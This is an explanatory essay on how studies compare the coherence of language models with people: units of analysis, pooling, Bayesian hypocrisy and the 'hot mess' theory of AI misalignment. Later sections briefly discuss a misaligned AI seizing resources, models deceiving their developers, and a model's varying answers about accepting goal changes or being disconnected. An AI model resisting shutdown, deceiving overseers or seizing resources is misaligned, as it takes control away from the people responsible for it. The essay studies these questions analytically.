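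It is less clear that the 100 GPT runs were 100 subjects. The temperature was 0, so runs could differ only through their prices or through small variations in how the servers handled requests. The researchers also sent the 25 questions back to back to reduce variation in the answers. If GPT could see its earlier answers, some of its consistency may come from that. Prompts that described the decision maker as a young child, an elderly person, or someone with an elementary school education made no difference to the scores, whereas scores in the human sample varied between demographic groups. The runs therefore look more like repeated observations of one subject than observations of 100 different subjects.

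Treating all of GPT's runs as one shopper barely affects the finding that GPT was consistent under the standard wording, because nearly every run was consistent. But it weakens the claim that GPT is more rational than people, because that shopper's scores change with the phrasing. "1 point returns 0.8 dollars" and "1.25 points return 1 dollar" describe the same price, but the second form lowered GPT's scores in all four versions. People's scores also fell, but by less. All eight of GPT's averages under the two alternative presentations are below 0.918, the average calculated from earlier experiments on people. Those experiments used other budgets, so the comparison is rough. Still, if each presentation counts as one observation, GPT's lead shrinks and may disappear.

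Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT falls back on an even split when the wording is unfamiliar. But a run that always split its points evenly would score 1, because it would spend the same share of its budget on each good every time. To score low, a run has to change its rule from one question to the next. When prices were stated the other way round, GPT clearly bought less of a good as its price rose in the food version, but it hardly did so in the risk and time versions, and it tended to buy more in the sharing version. These results are for one model from 2023, and newer ones may handle the rewording better.

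### People with answers, models with probabilities

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) measured each person's consistency before averaging over people. In one part of the study, each of 84 people answered several related questions about a single topic, such as euthanasia. In another, each of 81 people answered several paraphrases of the same question. For the models, the researchers used each prompt once and read the probability of each answer option.

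Moore and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing the distributions of answers to different questions. The measure is 0 if the distributions are identical, and reaches its maximum of about 0.46 if a respondent is certain of "yes" on half the questions and of "no" on the other half. On controversial American topics, people averaged 0.29 across related questions. The chat version of Meta's Llama 3 averaged 0.19, and the base version, which had not been trained as a chatbot, averaged 0.12. Moore and colleagues concluded that large models were at least as consistent as the human participants.

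People give answers, not probabilities, so the researchers treated each human answer as a probability of 0 or 1. As a result, the same respondent can get a different score depending on which side of the comparison they are on. The table shows three invented respondents, each answering two related questions. The figures use the square root of the divergence with natural logarithms, which reproduces the published maximum.

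| Chance of "yes" on each question | Score from probabilities, as for a model | Average score from single answers, as for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.23 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 100% and 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A respondent who answers by tossing a coin is perfectly consistent by the first method, which was used for the models, but contradicts itself half the time by the second. The first method therefore overstates the consistency of an undecided respondent, and it slightly understates that of a nearly certain one. This could explain the most surprising result, that base models are more consistent than chat models. The base version of Llama 3 scored between 0.07 and 0.20 on every topic, while the chat version and people both ranged from 0 to 0.45. A base model whose probabilities always stay near the middle would produce that narrow range even if it had no steady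 views. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

In effect, the study compares individual people with something closer to an opinion poll. A model that gives yes a 60% probability on two questions in a row resembles a population in which 60% say yes both times. Such a population scores 0 even if many of its members change sides between the questions. To compare the two on the same basis, a researcher could draw one answer per question from the model, as with a person, or compare the shares of people who say yes to each question. The second option needs a larger sample, because 84 people spread evenly over the 28 controversial topics come to three per topic.

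Other features of the design favour people. Someone who answers several paraphrases in one sitting may notice that they are the same question and repeat the first answer, while the models received every prompt separately. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the topic measure also has a problem that affects both people and models. A person may think euthanasia is morally wrong but want it to be legal. The measure counts this as inconsistency, so respondents who take one side on every question about a topic get better scores.

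The published conclusion might still hold if one subject meant the same thing for models and people. Llama 3's average was well below the human average. Drawing single answers would raise the scores of undecided models and lower those of confident ones, by an amount that depends on how decisive each model is.

### Thousands of reviewers as one reviewer

Moore and colleagues treated each person as a separate subject, but *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) pooled people into one. It compared human and model reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers rate a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and then give an overall score from 1 to 10. The data contained about 27,800 reviews by people and about as many by each of two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all of the same set of papers.

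To measure consistency, Kitch and Shah looked for the single rule that best predicts the overall score from the three ratings. The rule can take any form as long as a higher rating never lowers the predicted score. The rule's average squared error is the "irreducible error", and they take a lower value to mean more consistent preferences.

| | Irreducible error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.311 to 0.330 |
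| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.139 | 1.122 to 1.153 |
| People | 1.251 | 1.228 to 1.267 |

Based on the square roots, GPT-4o's scores typically differed from the rule by 0.6 points, and Llama's and people's by about 1.1.

This error measures how far a model departs from its own rule, but for people it also includes differences between evaluators. Suppose two reviewers rate a paper identically on all three criteria, and one always gives such papers 6 while the other always gives them 8. Each is perfectly consistent, but the best single rule predicts 7 and leaves an error of 1, which is most of the error reported for people. Kitch and Shah expected models to be more consistent because people bring their own preferences, while one model makes all its evaluations. They still describe the error as a measure of how consistent human evaluators' preferences are across reviews.

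A rough check using the published figures suggests that differences between reviewers would have to account for about 74% of the human error for a typical reviewer to be as consistent as GPT-4o, but only 9% for a typical reviewer to match Llama. GPT-4o might therefore still be more consistent than people if reviewers were measured individually, but the finding that Llama is about as consistent as people probably would not hold. Reviewers seem certain to differ at least somewhat in how they weigh the criteria, so the typical reviewer is likely to be more consistent than Llama.

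Later in the same paper, Kitch and Shah treat the same kind of leftover error as a difference between reviewers. They analysed 75,859 reviews for the 2026 conference and calculated how far each score was from the one the common rule implies. Under a simplified model of the selection process, they estimate that removing these gaps would change nearly 16% of decisions, which they take as a sign that differences in reviewers' preferences have a large effect. A researcher would need several reviews by each person to fit individual rules and find out how much of the gap is due to the reviewer.

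Pooling could also affect the shape of the rule. In the 2026 data, one extra point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall score when the other ratings were low and about 1.2 when they were high. Kitch and Shah conclude that reviewers do not simply add up weighted ratings. They may be right, but pooling reviewers who do add them up, each with different weights, could produce the same curve. If harsh reviewers mostly gave low ratings and counted each point as 0.4, while generous ones mostly gave high ratings and counted each as 1.2, the pooled curve would get steeper even though each reviewer's own rule was a straight line.

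GPT-4o's error may also be low partly because it used a narrower range of criterion ratings than people did. An evaluator that gave every paper a 6 would have an error of 0. Dividing the error by the variance of the evaluator's overall scores would show how much of the low error comes from this lack of variation.

### Eight hundred identical answers as eight hundred participants

Whether the judgments come from the same subject matters most in a study of hypocrisy. In 2019 Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji reported that people use statistics about men and women in their own estimates but condemn others for doing so. They called this Bayesian hypocrisy, after Bayes' rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

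In the main experiment, participants read about a man and a woman who work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. They estimated the chance that the man was the pilot, then estimated it again after learning that one of the two had talked to air traffic control. After unrelated trivia, they read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that Person X said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

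The human data came from 348 participants in the 2019 study. Each model supplied 840 sessions at a temperature of 1. Each session kept the whole conversation, so its answers were linked, as one person's are. People's median ratings of the statement were between 3 and 4, GPT-4o's were 2, and Claude's were 1. The researchers tested the models and people as independent groups and concluded that the models showed the same hypocrisy as people, but more strongly.

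Claude rated the statement 1 for fairness and 1 for justice in all 840 sessions. The researchers reported that their test against the midpoint was undefined for both ratings because neither varied. They read the uniformity as "mode collapse", the tendency of a model to produce one typical answer instead of a range. If so, the sessions show that Claude gave the same answer to eight versions of the prompts, not that 840 judges agreed, and further sessions would have added almost nothing.

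Whether Claude counts as one subject or many also affects how extreme it looks. In a pilot study with only the doctor scenario, about 56 of 199 people (28.1%) gave the lowest possible rating on all four scales, as Claude did in 99.5% of its sessions. Claude was far harsher than the human group when its 210 sessions were counted as participants, but as a single respondent it agreed with more than a quarter of the people. GPT-4o's ratings in the pilot were lower than people's on average (1.81 against 2.28) but higher at the median (2.00 against 1.75), so the middle person was harsher than the middle GPT-4o session. People in the main experiment gave milder ratings, so Claude would be more unusual among them.

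Uniform answers also inflate effect sizes. In the experiment on surgery, the models gave different estimates depending on whether the researchers first asked how often doctors and nurses operate. Vitali and Banaji measured this effect with a rank correlation, which was 0.74 for Claude and 0.33 for people. This correlation depends on how consistently one group's answers exceed the other's, however small the gap. Claude answered 100% in all 210 sessions with one order, and its median with the other was 95%.

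### Whether any single participant was a hypocrite

Hypocrisy requires the same person to use the statistics and condemn Person X, but the main analysis tests these separately, by checking whether the group's estimates are close to Bayes' rule and whether its ratings are below neutral. If 60% of a group used the statistics and 60% condemned Person X, both results could appear even if only 20% did both. Counting the individuals who did both would settle this for people. It hardly matters for Claude, because every session condemned the statement, so every session that used the statistics did both.

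Counting by session raises a different doubt about the models. In the surgery experiment, the models estimated in 99% to 100% of trials that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who has performed surgery is the doctor, whatever their sex. Person X's claim is then false, so a low accuracy rating is consistent with the models' estimates.

People usually thought that some nurses perform surgery, which makes sex relevant to who the doctor is. Suppose a participant thinks the man is 70% likely to be the doctor, and that 50% of doctors and 5% of nurses operate. Then the man is 96% likely to be the doctor if he has operated, and the woman is 81% likely to be the doctor if she has. A participant with these views who calls Person X inaccurate contradicts herself. So on accuracy alone, the human participants may have been less coherent than the models, which is the opposite of the published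 conclusion.

Before the surgery was mentioned, the models' median estimates gave the man a 67% (Claude) or 73% (GPT-4o) chance of being the doctor, so they did use sex as evidence. Some of their later estimates also fell short of the 100% that their other answers implied, so the estimates for men and women could still differ. But each session asked about only a man or only a woman who had operated. Asking about each in turn within one session would show whether a model makes the distinction that it criticizes.

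### Which errors favour the model and which favour people

Pooling people can bias the comparison in either direction, depending mainly on whether the measure counts spread or looks for contradictions in an average. Measures of spread favour the model, because disagreements between people add to the human total and a single model has no equivalent. When researchers instead check the pooled answers against a rule, the result often favours people, because individual contradictions cancel out. A model's contradictions can cancel out in the same way when researchers average its answers across different wordings of a question or use its probabilities in place of its answers.

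| Choice of unit or method | Where it occurs | Usually favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting one rule to many people and one rule to one model | Kitch and Shah | the model |
| Scoring people on single answers and models on probabilities | Moore and colleagues | undecided models |
| Testing the model with one familiar wording | Chen, Liu and colleagues | the model |
| Asking people related questions together and models separately | Moore and colleagues | people |
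| Checking two halves of a contradiction by group | Vitali and Banaji | neither reliably |
| Counting repeated runs as participants | Chen, Liu and colleagues; Vitali and Banaji | whichever side is already ahead |

Counting repeated runs of a model as separate participants only overstates how certain a gap between the model and people is. This made a result in the model's favour look more certain in the shopping study and a result against the model look more certain in the hypocrisy study.

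## Matching the model to a person, a group or a population

Each unit in those four comparisons suits some question. Kitch and Shah's pooled error is a poor measure of how consistent a typical reviewer is. But authors don't choose their reviewers, so it is a reasonable measure of how predictable the scores are for someone submitting a paper. A researcher has to decide what a comparison is for, pick the unit that fits, and use it for both the people and the models. The table lists four pairings.

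| Model | People | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh run | One person's single session | How often does a respondent who is asked once contradict itself? | Linked answers to the same questions from many people and many runs |
| Repeated samples of a fixed prompt | One person retested | How stable are the choices, and do the choice probabilities fit a ranking or a blend of rankings? | Equal numbers of repeated answers to each question on both sides |
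| A panel of personas | A sample of people | Does the model reproduce how opinions vary and fit together in a population? | Linked answers from a representative sample, matching personas, and retests of both |
| An ensemble (several samples combined into one answer) | A committee, or one person's averaged retests | How much inconsistency does combining answers remove? | Equal numbers of answers, combined by the same rule, and an estimate of how far errors are shared |

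The first pairing matches how most people use a chatbot. Chawla and colleagues point out that a user receives only one sampled answer, so a model can look stable on average while its users get very different advice. Someone who asks whether to accept a job offer doesn't benefit from the other answers the model might have given.

One run is a poor guide to the next. Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 samples to capture how much a model's answers vary. In their plastic bottle study, Grok 4.1 ranked third on average but produced 66 of the most original 1% of answers, 5.5 times as many as chance would predict. It could be the right model for someone who asks 50 times and keeps the best answer, even if another model is better for someone who asks once. A researcher studying people who ask once can still collect 1,000 runs, as long as each run is scored separately.

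Repeating the same questions gives choice probabilities for both people and models, so the same tests of transitivity apply. But the researcher sets the model's temperature, and at a temperature of 0 nearly any model will appear more consistent than a person. Results at several temperatures, including the default, would be more informative than results at one. If experimenters reword questions between sessions because people remember their answers, the model should get the same range of wordings.

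Lin suggests running a model until the estimate is precise enough, for instance until the margin of error on a five-point scale falls to 0.2. A model can always reach such a target, but a person may give up first. If a person gives 20 answers per question and a model gives 2,000, chance alone will produce more cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) in the person's majority choices than in the model's.

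A panel of personas makes sense for predicting survey results. Lin's standard is that simulated answers should match the averages and spread of people's answers and the correlations between questions, and most of the personas described earlier fail to meet it. Comparing average scores also requires measurement invariance, which means that a person and a persona with the same underlying attitude tend to give the same answers. Without it, a gap between the averages may come from the questionnaire rather than from a difference in attitude.

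A panel is a poor test of whether the model itself is coherent, because if the panel's majority preferences form a cycle, the model may have correctly reproduced a population like Condorcet's voters.

An ensemble of samples from one network is usually closer to one person's averaged retests than to a committee's answer, because the samples share the network's errors. A separately trained model might be a better stand-in for a second committee member. Bui and colleagues (2025) report that models fine-tuned with different random seeds can have the same accuracy and still disagree on 70% of individual answers. But models from different companies may be less independent than they seem, because Kim and colleagues (2025) found that larger models make more correlated errors, even across providers.

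### One model in many conversations

A person usually has one conversation at a time, while a company may run a model in thousands at once. Suppose a bank replaces 200 loan officers with one model, which approves a certain borderline application 60% of the time. Two applicants with identical finances may get different decisions. Compared with a single careful officer, the model looks erratic. But if 120 of the 200 officers would always approve the application and 80 would always refuse it, the bank was already treating applicants just as unequally. A fair comparison from an applicant's perspective is therefore between the model and the whole staff, including their disagreements.

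The model is also a single subject in that its prejudice would affect all the bank's applicants, while the same prejudice in one officer would affect only the applicants that officer sees.

Parallel conversations can also cost the owner money. Suppose a company uses a model to trade with suppliers, and the model follows a different one of Condorcet's three rankings in each of three conversations. It pays a small fee to exchange z for y in the first, y for x in the second, and x for z in the third. Each trade fits the ranking used in its conversation, but the company has paid three fees to get back what it started with. Scoring each conversation as a separate person would miss this loss, because three shoppers with those rankings would each have got something they preferred, whereas here one company pays for all three trades.

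### How pooling depth changes the result

The number of answers combined before testing, or pooling depth, can change a result even when nothing about the respondent changes. Suppose a system ranks three options xyz and picks the better option 60% of the time on each pair, with independent errors. If p is the chance of picking the better option, a set of three choices can be circular in two ways:

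p × p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p = p(1 − p)

With p = 0.6, the system makes circular choices 24% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing at random. The researcher can instead sample several answers to each question and take the majority answer.

| Answers per question | Majority picks the better option | Majority choices form a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% |
| 5 | 68% | 22% |
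| 25 | 85% | 13% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Suppose a person answers each question once and picks the better option 80% of the time, so she chooses in a circle 16% of the time. She looks more coherent than the system's single answers and less coherent than its majorities of 25. If she also answered each question 25 times, her majority choices would form a circle less than once in a thousand times. With 17 answers per question, the system's majority is right about 80% of the time, so it would look about as coherent as her single answers.

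Pooling both sides equally makes the comparison fair, but the depth still matters. Consider two invented systems:

- **System A** chooses x over y 80% of the time, y over z 80% of the time and x over z 60% of the time.
- **System B** chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each 55% of the time.

With single answers, A chooses in a circle 28% of the time and B 26%. When each choice is the majority of 25 answers, A's rate falls to 15% and B's rises to 36%. Most of A's circles come from noise around a ranking, and pooling answers reduces that noise. B has a slight circular preference, which noise partly hides in single answers. A study that reports both rates can distinguish these patterns, but the single-answer rate is the one that matters to someone who asks once.

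### Do smarter systems behave less coherently?

How much data is pooled, and whether a model is compared with a person, a group or a population, both matter when assessing a claim about advanced AI. A common worry is that a very intelligent system with a slightly wrong goal would pursue that goal relentlessly and seize resources along the way. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out in the blog post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that this worry assumes intelligence brings coherence, meaning consistent pursuit of a well-defined goal.

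He doubted it for three reasons. First, humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they hold inconsistent goals and undermine their own plans. Second, when language models misbehave, they are almost never pursuing another clear goal, and their behaviour changes with small details of the prompt or the random seed. Third, acting only to maximise one utility function is an extremely strong constraint, which should be harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. His "hot mess" hypothesis is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

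To test it, he recruited 14 acquaintances who had doctorates or were studying for them, and who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities in total, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. One person both listed entities and ranked them, but nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis.

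Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and sensibly cautioned that people may see incoherence in behaviour they don't understand. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

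The organisations raise the problem of units most clearly. A company's public behaviour pools the decisions of many people through votes, rules and managers, while a person's contradictions are visible to anyone who knows them. At least one rater placed every organisation above every individual in intelligence, because organisations are made of people. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that internal rules might let organisations pursue a goal more coherently than individuals do, and that it might be better to build frameworks in which many AI models work together than to make single models more powerful.

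The instructions also told raters to judge a machine learning model by its behaviour on the tasks people use it for. This is closer to judging a population of conversations than to judging one respondent. A chess program does one thing, while a chatbot writes poems, fixes software and gives medical advice for people who want incompatible things. The chatbot will therefore seem less directed at a single goal than the chess program, even if it is consistent within each conversation.

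A system with wider abilities also has more chances to contradict itself. The system that picks the better option 60% of the time makes circular choices in 24% of sets of three options. This rises to 60% for sets of four and 87% for sets of five, although its reliability on each pair is the same. An animal that chooses between few kinds of things may look coherent only because it has fewer chances to contradict itself.

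In the reply *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, one reader found the arguments reasonable but too weak to support the conclusion. He thought it more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Sohl-Dickstein had acknowledged part of this point, noting that a system may still become more effective at reaching its goals if its abilities grow faster than its coherence falls.

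### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters with measurements of language models. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, is one of the researchers. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors cancel out on average. It differs from transitivity because it requires questions with known answers and compares repeated answers to the same question. A model could have transitive preferences and high error-incoherence, or the reverse.

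Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, is right 70% of the time, and otherwise always picks the same wrong letter. The Brier score, one of several error measures Hägele and colleagues used, adds up the squared differences between the answer and the truth over all the options. The average score here is 0.6, with 0.18 from bias and 0.42 from variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.42 / 0.6 = 70%. For a question like this, error-incoherence always equals the model's accuracy, the chance that a new attempt would be right.

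The researchers kept each model fixed and sampled its answers repeatedly. For each question in GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU, they drew 30 samples, three with each of ten random sets of example questions placed before it. They ran every task in SWE-bench, where a model fixes faults in real software, 30 times, and drew 30 samples for each question about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between answers A and B on almost every sample, so a user who asked once would have seen only one of them. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest.

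Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long each model reasoned about them, and errors came more from variance on the questions with longer reasoning. This held for Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. Questions with longer reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared samples for the same question. Samples with above-median reasoning length were about as accurate as the rest but had much higher error-incoherence.

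In the Qwen3 family, with models of up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 followed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

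They also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, so variance made up an increasing share of the remaining error. However, the networks always chose the most likely token, and the variance describes the spread of results over 4,096 starting points. This is closer to asking a set of different questions than to asking one question repeatedly.

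Hägele and colleagues suggest that random errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. This is probably true, but consistent errors can accumulate faster. If each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and a constant drift of 0.1, then after ten steps the variance is 10 and the squared bias is 1. After 100 steps both are 100, and beyond that the squared bias is larger. Accumulation alone therefore can't explain why variance makes up a larger share of the error on longer tasks. Models may be better at correcting drift than random errors, or longer tasks may differ in some other way.

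### What averaging does to these errors

Hägele and colleagues also tested ensembles, using 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. The model gave a probability for each option, and they averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers, comparing ten non-overlapping groups of each size. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias did not change. For example, a model with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3 has an error-incoherence of 75%. Averaging 32 answers reduces the variance to about 0.009 and the error-incoherence to 9%.

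Committees often vote instead of averaging, and voting can change the bias. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of 25 answers is right only 15% of the time. By the measure above, error-incoherence falls from 40% to 15%, but only because the voting ensemble is wrong more consistently. Comparing an ensemble that averages with a committee that votes would mix up the effects of averaging and voting.

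The researchers warn that ensembles are often impractical for systems that act in the world, because these systems often can't undo an action and try again. An assistant can draft an email 32 times before sending it, but if it deletes a customer's files, it may not be able to restore them.

A single answer may already contain some pooling. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model tested except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think backtracking and correcting mistakes during reasoning may work much like an ensemble. People also reconsider before they answer. Two answers that each count as one draw may therefore involve different amounts of internal checking, which the researcher can't observe.

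### How the unit could change the trend

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic objects that a ratio doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it is almost always right. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. The critic also says that the analysis largely assumes away models that deceive their developers. The table uses two invented models to show how much depends on the measure.

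| | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence, one answer | Error-incoherence, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 33% | 5% |
| Large model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 67% | 17% |

The large model has higher error-incoherence than the small one at either depth, but its answers vary half as much, and a user would find it more accurate and more consistent. Averaging the same number of independent answers from each model never changes which has the higher error-incoherence. But if a researcher compared the average of ten answers from the large model with single answers from the small one, the large model would have the lower error-incoherence, 17% against 33%.

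The ratio can also rise just because a model improves. If its accuracy on a hard question goes from 10% to 60%, and it always gives the same wrong letter when it errs, its error-incoherence on that question also goes from 10% to 60%. On an easy set, a larger model may get most questions right every time and a few wrong every time, which lowers the ratio for the set. This could explain part of the difference between easy and hard questions, but it is a weaker explanation for the result on reasoning length, where the two groups of samples had similar accuracy.

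Choosing a different unit could even reverse the trend with size. In statistics, variance in this formula usually means differences between models trained separately on the same task. Hägele and colleagues instead measure variation within one trained model, which is like retesting one person. Suppose three separately trained copies of a model each repeat a single wrong answer every time, and the three answers are all different. Each copy has an error-incoherence of 0, but the population of three has an error-incoherence of a third, because the differences between copies now count as variance.

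If larger models make more similar errors, as Kim and colleagues found, variation between copies may shrink with size while variation within each copy accounts for a growing share of its errors. Larger models could then look less coherent as individuals and more coherent as a population. Testing this would require training several copies at each size, which is expensive.

The unit of analysis may also help reconcile these results with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models had more coherent preferences. They pooled 20 answers per pair of options, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measure. Questions about preferences also have no correct answer from which to calculate bias. A larger model could have clearer majority preferences and also make errors that are less predictable from one attempt to the next.

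Lin advises treating a comparison of fewer than five independent models as a description of those models only. The frontier results come from three models, two of them from the same company, and the Qwen3 models of different sizes are closely related. These results are reasonable evidence that a larger model does not always make more consistent errors, but weak evidence of a general law about intelligence.

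None of these measurements shows whether the models are less coherent than people. Hägele and colleagues report no human answers to the test questions, only the rankings from Sohl-Dickstein's survey. The closest human equivalent would be to have scientists answer the same GPQA questions repeatedly, each time after seeing a different set of examples. The scientists would remember their answers, so the researcher would probably have to give them and the models the same new versions of each question.
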